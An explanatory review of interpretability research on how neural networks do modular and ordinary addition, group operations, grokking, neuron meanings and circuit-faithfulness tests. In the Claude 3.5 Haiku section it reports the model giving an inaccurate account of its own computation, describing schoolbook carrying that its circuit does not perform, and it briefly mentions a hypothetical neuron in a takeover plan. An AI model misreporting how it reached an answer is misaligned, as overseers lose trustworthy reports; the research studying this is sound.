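For 8 + 6, step 2 gives a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which correspond to an angle of 60 degrees. In step 3, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

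Step 4 is necessary because 113 numbers are crowded onto one circle. If they were in their usual order, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a tiny error could change the output. The network therefore uses several circles with the numbers in different orders. On a circle with frequency *k*, going from one number to the next means moving *k* places round, so *w* = 2π*k*/113. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers just above and below it score about −2 each.

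### The evidence for the Clock

The first evidence came from the weights. A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves, and a pattern over 113 numbers has 56 possible frequencies. Only six of these were strong in the vectors that the network uses to represent its inputs, and its later parts made substantial use of five. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. A weighted sum of the scores from step 3 explained 95% of the variation in the network's final scores.

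Nanda and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the network (ablation) and measured the effect on the loss. The loss is a measure of error that also depends on how confident the network is in each answer.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 3% higher |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the final scores | 70% lower |
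| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry their cosines and sines | 50% lower |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so the network did worse than chance without these ten directions. With only these directions, it did better than the full network, which suggests that the other directions were mostly noise left over from training.

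Knowing the final solution also let the researchers look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only the five key frequencies, and how well it did on the training questions without them. The network memorised the training answers for the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually built the wave-based solution and relied on it more and more, although test accuracy hardly moved. Test accuracy jumped only after that, up to about 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. The sudden jump thus ended a gradual process, but the measurements could not predict when it would come, and they required knowing which frequencies the network would end up using.

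This account comes close to full mechanistic understanding. It covers every stage from input to output and correctly predicts what happens when a part is removed. Its least certain part is step 2, which multiplies cosines and sines. A neuron of this kind can add its inputs and set negative totals to zero, but it cannot multiply directly. Nanda and colleagues showed that the right products were present in the neurons' output and attributed them to the attention layer and the neurons together. Most later disputes are about this step.

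### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks with the modulus 59. In some, they fixed the attention layer to always treat the two numbers equally, so it could not multiply them. These networks still learned to add perfectly, and the numbers still lay on circles, but their outputs did not fit the Clock.

These networks average the two points instead of adding the angles. On the twelve-hour clock, 8 is at (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is at (−1, 0). Their midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210 degrees. That is half of 420, the sum of the two angles, so doubling it gives the right answer, 2. The midpoints of other pairs that add up to 2 are on the same straight line through the centre, which runs from 30 to 210 degrees. The network only has to identify the line closest to the midpoint. These lines divide the inside of the circle into slices, which is why the method is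 called Pizza.

The general formula for the midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2))

The part in brackets gives the direction and the part in front gives the distance from the centre. To double the angle without multiplying, a network can use absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. (At 210 degrees it gives 0.37 instead of 0.5, and real networks use more elaborate combinations.) Absolute values are easy for these neurons, since one neuron can handle the positive values and another the negative ones. The score for an answer *c* is then about

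|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The right answer therefore gets a weaker score when the two numbers are further apart on the circle:

| Sum on a twelve-hour clock | Angles | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 30° and 30° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 240° and 180° | 1 | 0.87 |
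| 11 + 3 = 2 | 330° and 90° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 + 2 = 10 | 240° and 60° | 1 | 0 |

When two numbers lie exactly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is on every line. The midpoint for 8 + 2 is therefore the same as for 7 + 1, although the answers are 10 and 8, so a Pizza network with one circle cannot give the right answer to both. A Clock network can, because it adds the angles, and 240 + 60 is 300 degrees, or 10 o'clock. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the score can still fall to about 0.03 for numbers that are nearly opposite. A Pizza network solves this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

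Researchers can use this weakness to test which algorithm a network uses. When Zhong and colleagues restricted their Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed on pairs with particular differences between *a* and *b*. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. Their Clock network was right every time with three circles, and with one circle its accuracy did not depend on the difference between *a* and *b*. On each of the Pizza network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

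They also varied the strength of attention continuously and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as it increased. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for arranging numbers on circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these unexplained.

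### From sums to shuffles

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Turns of a clock hand form a group, and so do shuffles of five cards. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing any two in succession has the same effect as a single shuffle. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve all such tasks in the same way, using what mathematicians call representations. A representation assigns a matrix, a square grid of numbers, to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. According to this account, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and compares the result with the matrix for each possible answer *c*. For a clock, the matrices are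 rotations and the comparison gives 2cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

In a network trained on the shuffles, Chughtai and colleagues found that scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the output. Using only this part of the output lowered the loss by 70%. Networks from different training runs used different representations, so the researchers concluded that networks share a general method but not the parts that carry it out.

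Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons respond to something much simpler than a matrix. For instance, one neuron might help determine whether the combined shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position 5. It compares the position where the first shuffle puts that card with the position from which the second shuffle moves a card to position 5. The neuron adds a number for one position and subtracts the corresponding number for the other, so the total is zero if the positions match and positive or negative if they don't. Other neurons with the signs reversed handle the negative cases. There are 25 questions of this form, and the answers together identify the combined shuffle.

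A set of shuffles such as "all those that move card 1 to position 5" is called a coset. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on the five-card task and tested this account by altering them. When they reversed the sign of the numbers for one of the two shuffles, accuracy fell from almost 100% to 0%. It did not fall when they reversed both, because the numbers still cancelled. When they replaced the neurons' cut-off at zero with an absolute value, the networks' loss fell sharply, even though the networks had not been trained that way. This fits the coset account, in which only the distance from zero matters. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for a trivial form that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. They also showed that counting shared cosets would produce the output pattern that Chughtai's team had taken as evidence for matrices.

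Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both accounts had found real properties of the weights but not how the neurons work together. They proved that a neuron's input weights have both properties only if they come from a small set of vectors that the shuffles merely rearrange. In the simplest case, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each card. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, which explains why networks in the earlier work used one representation much more often than another of the same size. The common one needs five vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

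Wu and colleagues also repeated the damage tests on a network that the coset account could not apply to and got qualitatively similar results, so passing those tests is weak evidence for cosets. They preferred to check an explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. By that standard, they claimed to understand only about half of their 100 networks.

### One algorithm behind the variants

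McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all the circuits for modular addition are versions of one algorithm. They based it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a large remainder problem into smaller ones. For example, to add 8 and 6 on a twelve-hour clock, one can divide both numbers by 3 and by 4. Dividing by 3 leaves remainders of 2 and 0, which add to 2, so the answer must be a number that leaves 2 when divided by 3, which allows 2, 5, 8 and 11. Dividing by 4 leaves 0 and 2, which also add to 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2, the only number in both lists.

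A prime modulus such as 113 cannot be split up in this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate cosets, groups of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. With a frequency of 14, numbers eight apart are neighbours. If the right answer is 36, the nearest numbers on this circle are 20, 28, 44 and 52. With a frequency of 35, numbers 42 apart are neighbours, so the nearest to 36 are 65, 107, 78 and 7. The two groups have only 36 in common. The groups that real neurons respond to are wider, so a network needs more than two circles.

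They also calculated how many circles are enough. Suppose a network uses *m* randomly chosen frequencies for a modulus *n*. The right answer then beats every other answer by more than *δm*, with probability at least *ρ*, if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1)

For a modulus of 113, a margin of *δ* = 0.1 and a probability of 90%, *m* has to be at least 6, close to the five frequencies in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. For a modulus ten times as large, *m* = 8 is enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

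The account covers Clock and Pizza networks with up to four layers, as well as plain networks without attention. Over a wide range of training settings, the researchers could replace neurons with simple waves and keep the accuracy. But the account is so general that someone who knows only that a network narrows down the answer using several circles cannot predict that it will struggle with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. That prediction comes from the Pizza account. McCracken and colleagues compare the general algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can write in different ways, and for some purposes the differences matter. They do not know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why some one-layer networks use every possible frequency while others use a handful.

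Later in 2025, several members of the same team argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that networks classed as Clocks and Pizzas use the same circuit. If the attention layer added the angles, the neurons' inputs would form a ring, because every sum would be a point on the circle. In a Pizza network, the inputs should fill a disc, because midpoints lie inside the circle. The researchers downloaded one network of each kind that Zhong's team had published and found a disc in both. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed nearly the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

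This is strong evidence about what reaches the neurons in networks with the modulus 59. It conflicts with the earlier claim that the attention layer does the multiplying. It conflicts less with the formulas that Nanda and colleagues fitted, because those describe the neurons' outputs after the cut-off at zero, and applying a cut-off to a sum of two waves creates products of waves. A difference between the two kinds of network is also still unexplained. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score for the right answer varies among pairs that are equally far apart, compared with how much it varies overall. The ratio was 0.17 in their Pizza network and 0.85 in their Clock network, so distance affected the score far more in the Pizza network.

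### Why training produces waves

None of these accounts explains why training leads to waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in a 512-neuron network trained on addition modulo 23. The network sums its two inputs before they reach the neurons, so it cannot use attention to multiply them.

Each neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of all eleven possible frequencies. Each frequency has a strength and a phase, the position of the wave's peak. A frequency grows fastest if it starts strong and its phase in the output weights is close to twice its phase in the input weights. It grows faster as it gets stronger, so one frequency soon dominates the neuron. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which the random starting weights are the tickets. They proved the result for a simplified network whose neurons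 square their inputs, and saw the same final pattern in ordinary networks.

They also explained how the neurons produce an answer together. One neuron's output contains the right signal along with errors that depend on its phase. If the phases are spread evenly, most of the errors cancel, as in a vote among people with different biases. In the idealised network, the score for an answer *j* to *x* + *y* with modulus *p* is proportional to

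- −1 + *p*/2 if *j* is the right answer;
- −1 + *p*/4 if *j* is 2*x* or 2*y*;
- −1 otherwise.

This assumes that *x* and *y* differ. For 8 + 6 with the modulus 23, the right answer, 14, gets 10.5. The answers 16 (8 + 8) and 12 (6 + 6) tie for second with 4.75, and every other answer gets −1. Predicting all these scores is much more detailed than predicting only that the network will be right.

He and colleagues found that they could replace the cut-off with an absolute value or a square after training without losing any accuracy. Replacing it with a linear function or a cube lowered accuracy to about 4%, the same as guessing. The cut-off equals half the input plus half its absolute value, and the half-input terms cancel across the neurons. This probably helps explain why the absolute value worked so well in the card-shuffling networks.

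*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, November 2026) showed that for group tasks, researchers can calculate before training where a network will end up storing the information it needs. For the shuffles of five cards, this is a particular 16-dimensional part of a 120-dimensional space. There are two equally small candidates, but all 20 ordinary runs ended up in the same one. Confining the network's input vectors to this part from the start cut the typical time to grokking from 64,050 steps to 150. When the vectors were confined to a random part of the same size, the network could not even memorise the training questions.

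They also confined networks to parts of the space in which some shuffles look identical, and calculated how many test questions such a network could still get right. In one experiment they calculated 149 out of 8,640, and all ten networks got exactly 149 right. Networks trained without this restriction moved towards the predicted part on their own. At the end of training, the median network had about 90% of the squared length of its input vectors there, compared with the 13% expected by chance. But eight of the 20 networks stopped between 33% and 58% and still answered correctly, so a network can work without closely matching the prediction.

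### Do the accounts conflict?

Some of these accounts describe the same network at different levels. The remainder account describes what the circles do together, whereas the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of combining the numbers on a single circle. Jeong and colleagues calculated where the information will be, but not how the neurons use it. Cosets and representations also turned out to be two properties of the same weights.

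Other disagreements are factual, namely whether the attention layer multiplies and whether the neurons in the shuffling networks do. Later evidence is against the original account on both questions. The finding that the addition networks usually represent numbers as waves and combine several frequencies has held up. Researchers have mainly changed their minds about the step in between, where the network combines its two inputs.

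The ablation tests in the 2023 study could hardly have distinguished a Clock network from a Pizza network, because removing a key frequency damages both. The tests were evidence that the network used those frequencies, but they didn't show how it combined them. In general, more than one circuit can fit the same network. As with the shape and position rules for stars and moons, telling the Clock from the Pizza required a case on which they differ, such as 8 + 2.

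Later accounts of these networks explained results that had puzzled earlier researchers, and some predict exact numbers of correct answers. Still, these revisions are a reason to be careful with explanations of larger networks, where researchers have fewer ways to notice a mistake. Stander and colleagues drew the same lesson from their own dispute, and advised treating any proposed mechanism as a theory until someone has tested it thoroughly.

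### What small networks can show about large ones

In small networks, training can produce a compact, accurate procedure that nobody programmed, and people can recover it from the weights. A small change in a network's design can alter the procedure without affecting accuracy. Small networks are also useful for testing methods of explanation, because a method that misleads people about clock arithmetic will probably mislead them about harder tasks.

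These examples are much weaker evidence of how often large networks contain procedures this tidy. Modular addition has a short exact solution, so a short explanation was always possible. Lillicrap and Kording argued that object recognition may have no such solution. The researchers could also test every possible input, and mathematicians had already developed the right tools for the task. Nobody has these advantages with a language model or a medical classifier.

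The same kind of structure is easy to miss without the right mathematical tools. In networks trained on modular multiplication, Furuta and colleagues saw all frequencies in use and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) extended the analysis of addition to these networks using the discrete logarithm, which relabels each number by the power to which a fixed number must be raised to produce it and so turns multiplication into addition. Researchers have no such theory for relabeling the inputs to a network that predicts a person's sex from an image of the retina. Jeong and colleagues note that their method is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure. Even on group tasks, it stops working if the inputs first pass through an ordinary encoder, a network that turns raw data such as images into vectors.

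There is some evidence that large networks contain comparable circuits. For example, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a general addition mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. But Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one behaviour of one small network. They expected larger models, which use more circuits to do harder things, to need methods that automate much of this work.

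## How far large language models have been read

Ordinary addition is a good test of whether the methods that worked on clock arithmetic also work on language models, because the answers are easy to check and people already know several ways to compute them. Language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text, and it is a tiny part of what they do. Three research teams have traced how a language model adds, and their descriptions sound different.

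### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied the openly available models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They tested bare problems such as "226 − 68 =" in all four arithmetic operations, and kept only those the model got right. Most of their results concern the smaller Llama, which reads and writes any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token (the unit of text a model handles at once). It therefore has to produce the whole answer in one step, with no written working.

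To find the parts of the model involved in arithmetic, researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on a problem whose answer was 158, but replaced the output of one component with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model's preference moved from 158 towards 38, the component was involved. This showed that a few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. There, the layers of neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. A probe could recover the answer accurately from layer 16 onwards, but not earlier.

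Nikankin and colleagues then kept this circuit and replaced the activity of everything outside it with its average on arithmetic problems. The circuit scored 0.96 for how strongly it favoured the right answer, on a scale where 0 is a fully averaged model and 1 is the intact one. Because the circuit still included most of the neuron layers, this score is less informative than the finding that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the 16 later layers were enough for a high score.

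Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within some interval. No single neuron picks out 158, but each one whose pattern matches raises that answer's score a little. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, a collection of memorised rules of thumb rather than a general procedure or a table of memorised sums. For each operation, their program matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons to at least one type of rule from a list they had drawn up.

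To test whether the rules mattered, the researchers turned off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems covered by the rule fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. They also used only a problem and the list of rules to choose which neurons to turn off. Turning off 25 of these neurons per layer brought Pythia's accuracy close to zero, while turning off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. This is good evidence for the account because it shows that someone who knows the rules can predict which neurons the model needs for a particular problem.

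The account explains mistakes less well. If the model failed because it had too few rules for some problems, wrong answers should involve fewer relevant neurons than right ones, but in a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones involved more. The neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support when the model got it wrong, but this hardly explains the error, since giving the correct answer too little support is more or less the same thing as making an error.

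### Numbers on a helix

A few months later, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They again tested GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They found that the models place each number on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Combining a line with a circle gives a helix, so they call the whole arrangement a generalised helix. It describes a number *a* with nine values:

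*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining angles, as in the Clock algorithm from the small networks. For 36 + 59, the angles would be:

| Period of the circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | Conclusion about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
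| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

As in the small networks, the circles complement each other. Neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart on the largest circle, which has period 100, but 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10. The small circles can therefore determine the last digit, while the largest gives the approximate size. The line separates numbers such as 95 and 195, which fall at the same point on the largest circle.

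To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, then overwrote the activity at that number with the nine-value helix description of the original one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 increase from copying in the real activity. A description with nine powers of *a* raised the score by only 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. But the helix did worse than another compressed description on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably does not capture everything the models represent about numbers.

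Kantamneni and Tegmark also followed the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the final position. Neuron layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. GPT-J still completed 80% of the problems when only 1% of its neurons worked normally and the rest were fixed at their averages. When the researchers replaced the inputs to the working neurons with formulas made of waves and straight lines, the model kept about 75% of its performance with the real inputs.

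They could not determine how layers 14 to 18 combine two helices into one. They suspect that the layers use the trigonometric identities from the Clock algorithm, but a network using the Pizza method could also produce a helix for the sum. It seems safer to treat the Clock as a hypothesis here, because researchers repeatedly changed their minds about the combining step in the small networks, and because the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, although Llama was by far the best at adding.

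### 36 + 59 in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the same kind of sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Its circuit-tracing method, from a companion paper by the same team, replaces the neuron layers with features that are easier to name and that approximately reproduce the layers' output. Researchers can then graph which features strengthen or weaken which others for a single prompt.

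For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths that run side by side:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum of about 92.
- The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which favours answers ending in 5.

The estimate can be rough, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If it narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer has to be 95.

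The feature for "6 plus 9" is like an entry in a memorised addition table. Lindsey and colleagues also found it active in text that contains no written sum, such as a journal citation in which the year follows from the volume number. This suggests that the model reuses the feature for addition in different settings.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had reached 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, in which the units must be added before the tens digit is known. In the graph, separate paths produce the size and the last digit, and nothing is carried. The researchers think that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to add by a separate route during training. Nothing in ordinary training would make the two match, because the schoolbook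 explanation accurately predicts what a person would write whether or not the network adds that way.

The graph only partly explains how Claude computed the sum. The substitute features leave some of the model's activity unexplained, and the method doesn't explain why the attention heads attend to the tokens they do. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and, even for those, captured only a small part of the mechanism.

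### Are the three accounts compatible?

| Study | Model studied most closely | Interventions | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Swapping activity between problems; turning off neurons | Circuit scores 0.96; 91% of important neurons fit a rule |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Overwriting activity with a fitted helix or wave formulas | Helix has 86% of the effect of real activity; neuron formulas keep about 75% of performance |
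| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppressing or activating features | No overall figure for addition |

These figures measure different things, so the highest one does not identify the best explanation. The 0.96 describes a circuit that includes whole layers of neurons, regardless of what those neurons do. The 86% measures how well nine values can replace one of the inputs, so it covers only the start of the calculation.

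Despite their different titles, the accounts overlap. A neuron that follows a wave with period 10 responds to every tenth sum, so one researcher could describe it as reading a circle and another as applying the rule "the result ends in 5". Claude's last-digit path does the same job. Claude's estimate of the sum's size corresponds to the line and the largest circle in GPT-J, and to rules in Llama such as "the result is between 150 and 180".

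They disagree about whether these pieces form a single procedure. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the models' mistakes with the reliability that a genuine algorithm would have. But a model that carried out the Clock algorithm imprecisely would make mistakes too. It would be more informative to look at individual neurons on a wide range of problems. A neuron that purely follows a wave with period 100 and responds to sums between 150 and 180 should also respond to sums between 50 and 80, whereas a neuron that has memorised the range should not. (Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas include a straight-line term as well as waves, so a neuron could fall somewhere in between.)

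The Claude result suggests a compromise, in which a model uses a memorised table for single digits within a procedure that works for many pairs of numbers. That seems the most likely description of the open models too, but nobody has tested all three accounts on the same model and the same problems. Which account is right may also depend on how a model reads numbers. Gemma 2 9B, for example, reads each digit separately, so it needs a further method to combine them.

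### One job per neuron

The addition studies explain one skill with a few thousand neurons. Reading a whole network would be much easier if each neuron kept the same meaning across tasks, but for years most researchers thought that neurons did not. Many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons, so researchers trained sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

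Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the view that single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this view was mostly a mistake. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an early image network, responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it. One neuron in a language model responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters and to some Bengali. The strings turned out to be encoded web addresses containing "pr" words, and the Bengali was also connected to "pr".

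Cammarata attributes most of the remaining odd mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

| Model | Date of audit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (307,200 neurons) | 2023 | About 1.7% of neurons interpretable |
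| GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 neurons | 2026 | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | About 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood |

The Hindustan Times reported the GPT-2 XL comparison, and the Qwen figures come from the essay. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. A neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one meaning each, so counting poles makes the result look better than counting whole neurons would.

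The blogger thezvi pointed out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Even the two figures for GPT-2 XL were measured by different standards. The 2023 project graded written descriptions by how well they predicted a neuron's activity, which is stricter than judging whether a neuron has one main meaning. With 500 neurons, the sampling error on the 70% figure is only about four points either way, so the result depends much more on the definition of "one main meaning" than on which neurons were sampled. Cammarata agrees that the exact number depends on how much weak activity is included and what counts as a single thing.

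### Testing the descriptions

A better test of a neuron's description is whether it predicts the neuron's activity. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, had AI agents experiment on the neurons of another Qwen model and write a description of each one. They then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model that had only the description could tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
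- The researchers disabled a neuron, then replaced its activity word by word with what the description predicted. For strong activity, this repaired 73% of the damage that they could have repaired.
- Working from the descriptions, a model wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% comes from an easy test. Random text rarely has anything to do with Colorado, so a description as vague as "American places" would be enough to detect a Colorado neuron. The 73% is stronger evidence because the prediction has to be close enough for the rest of the network to use.

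The descriptions work best for strong activity, so it matters how much the model depends on weak activity. Tigges and colleagues turned off the weakest 92.2% of activations at every step in the neuron layers they tested, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This result comes from one model, of a type that uses only some of its neurons for each token.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, which uses all its neurons for each token, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. If this pattern continues, a complete account of a single prediction will get longer as models grow, even if each neuron becomes easier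 to name.

### Is a list of names enough?

Neel Nanda, who led the study of clock arithmetic and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was less impressed than many readers. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and some of the examples still look polysemantic to him. This complaint is reasonable, because someone who knew only that the "iy" neuron detects "iy" would not predict its response to "do it yourself", even though the neuron's history explains how its meanings came together.

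Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron were named correctly. The Hindustan Times reports his worry that people may understand some of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they understand all of it. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The point is sound, because a list of what each neuron detects does not include the combinations.

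A rough calculation shows how quickly small gaps add up. Suppose that researchers understand 97% of neurons, that some behaviour depends on 100 of them, and that the gaps fall at random. The chance that they understand all 100 is then

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The gaps in what people can explain about real models are not random, and one unexplained neuron may hardly matter. Still, people might be able to label nearly every neuron in a model without being able to fully explain many of its behaviours.

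Researchers at Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that helps produce the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in unrelated text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture of hacking and scripture when judged by the texts that activate it, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention "John".

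In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result supports Cammarata's general view but is narrower, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

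### From a feature to its role in a computation

A neuron's role also depends on which later parts of the network use its output, and researchers can easily get this wrong. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, found that a car feature in an image network spread into a group of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve, and this became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron retrieves it from that group, so they were wrong about why the feature spread there.

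Arora and colleagues use gradients to find such connections between neurons. To test whether a proposed circuit is the right one, researchers usually keep the circuit, replace the rest of the model's activity and measure how closely the output matches the original, as Nikankin and colleagues did. The resulting score is called faithfulness.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores pick the better of two circuits of equal size. They used four tasks for which earlier researchers had already identified circuits in language models, such as completing a range of years so that the second year is later than the first. They also used ten small networks built around known mechanisms. For each pair of circuits they compared two results:

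1. The faithfulness score on 100 prompts, which measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's.
2. The share of 100 new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, including the same mistakes.

The score ranks two circuits in the wrong order when the higher-scoring one agrees with the model less often. Among circuits that four automatic methods found on the language-model tasks, this happened in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

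The mistakes became more common when the researchers changed what they put in place of the rest of the model. To test this without relying on any search method, they swapped some parts of the known circuits for other parts. The table gives the range across the four language-model tasks.

| Replacement for activity outside the circuit | Pairs in which the score picks the worse circuit |
|---|---|
| Activity from another prompt | 4% to 8% |
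| Average activity | 6% to 25% |
| Zero | 19% to 53% |

Geng and colleagues blame the replacement itself. Parts inside the circuit get some of their inputs from outside it, so after the replacement they receive signals they would never get in the intact model. A circuit can score well because it works with these unusual signals, not because the model normally uses it. When the researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the score switched to favoring the better circuit in 96.

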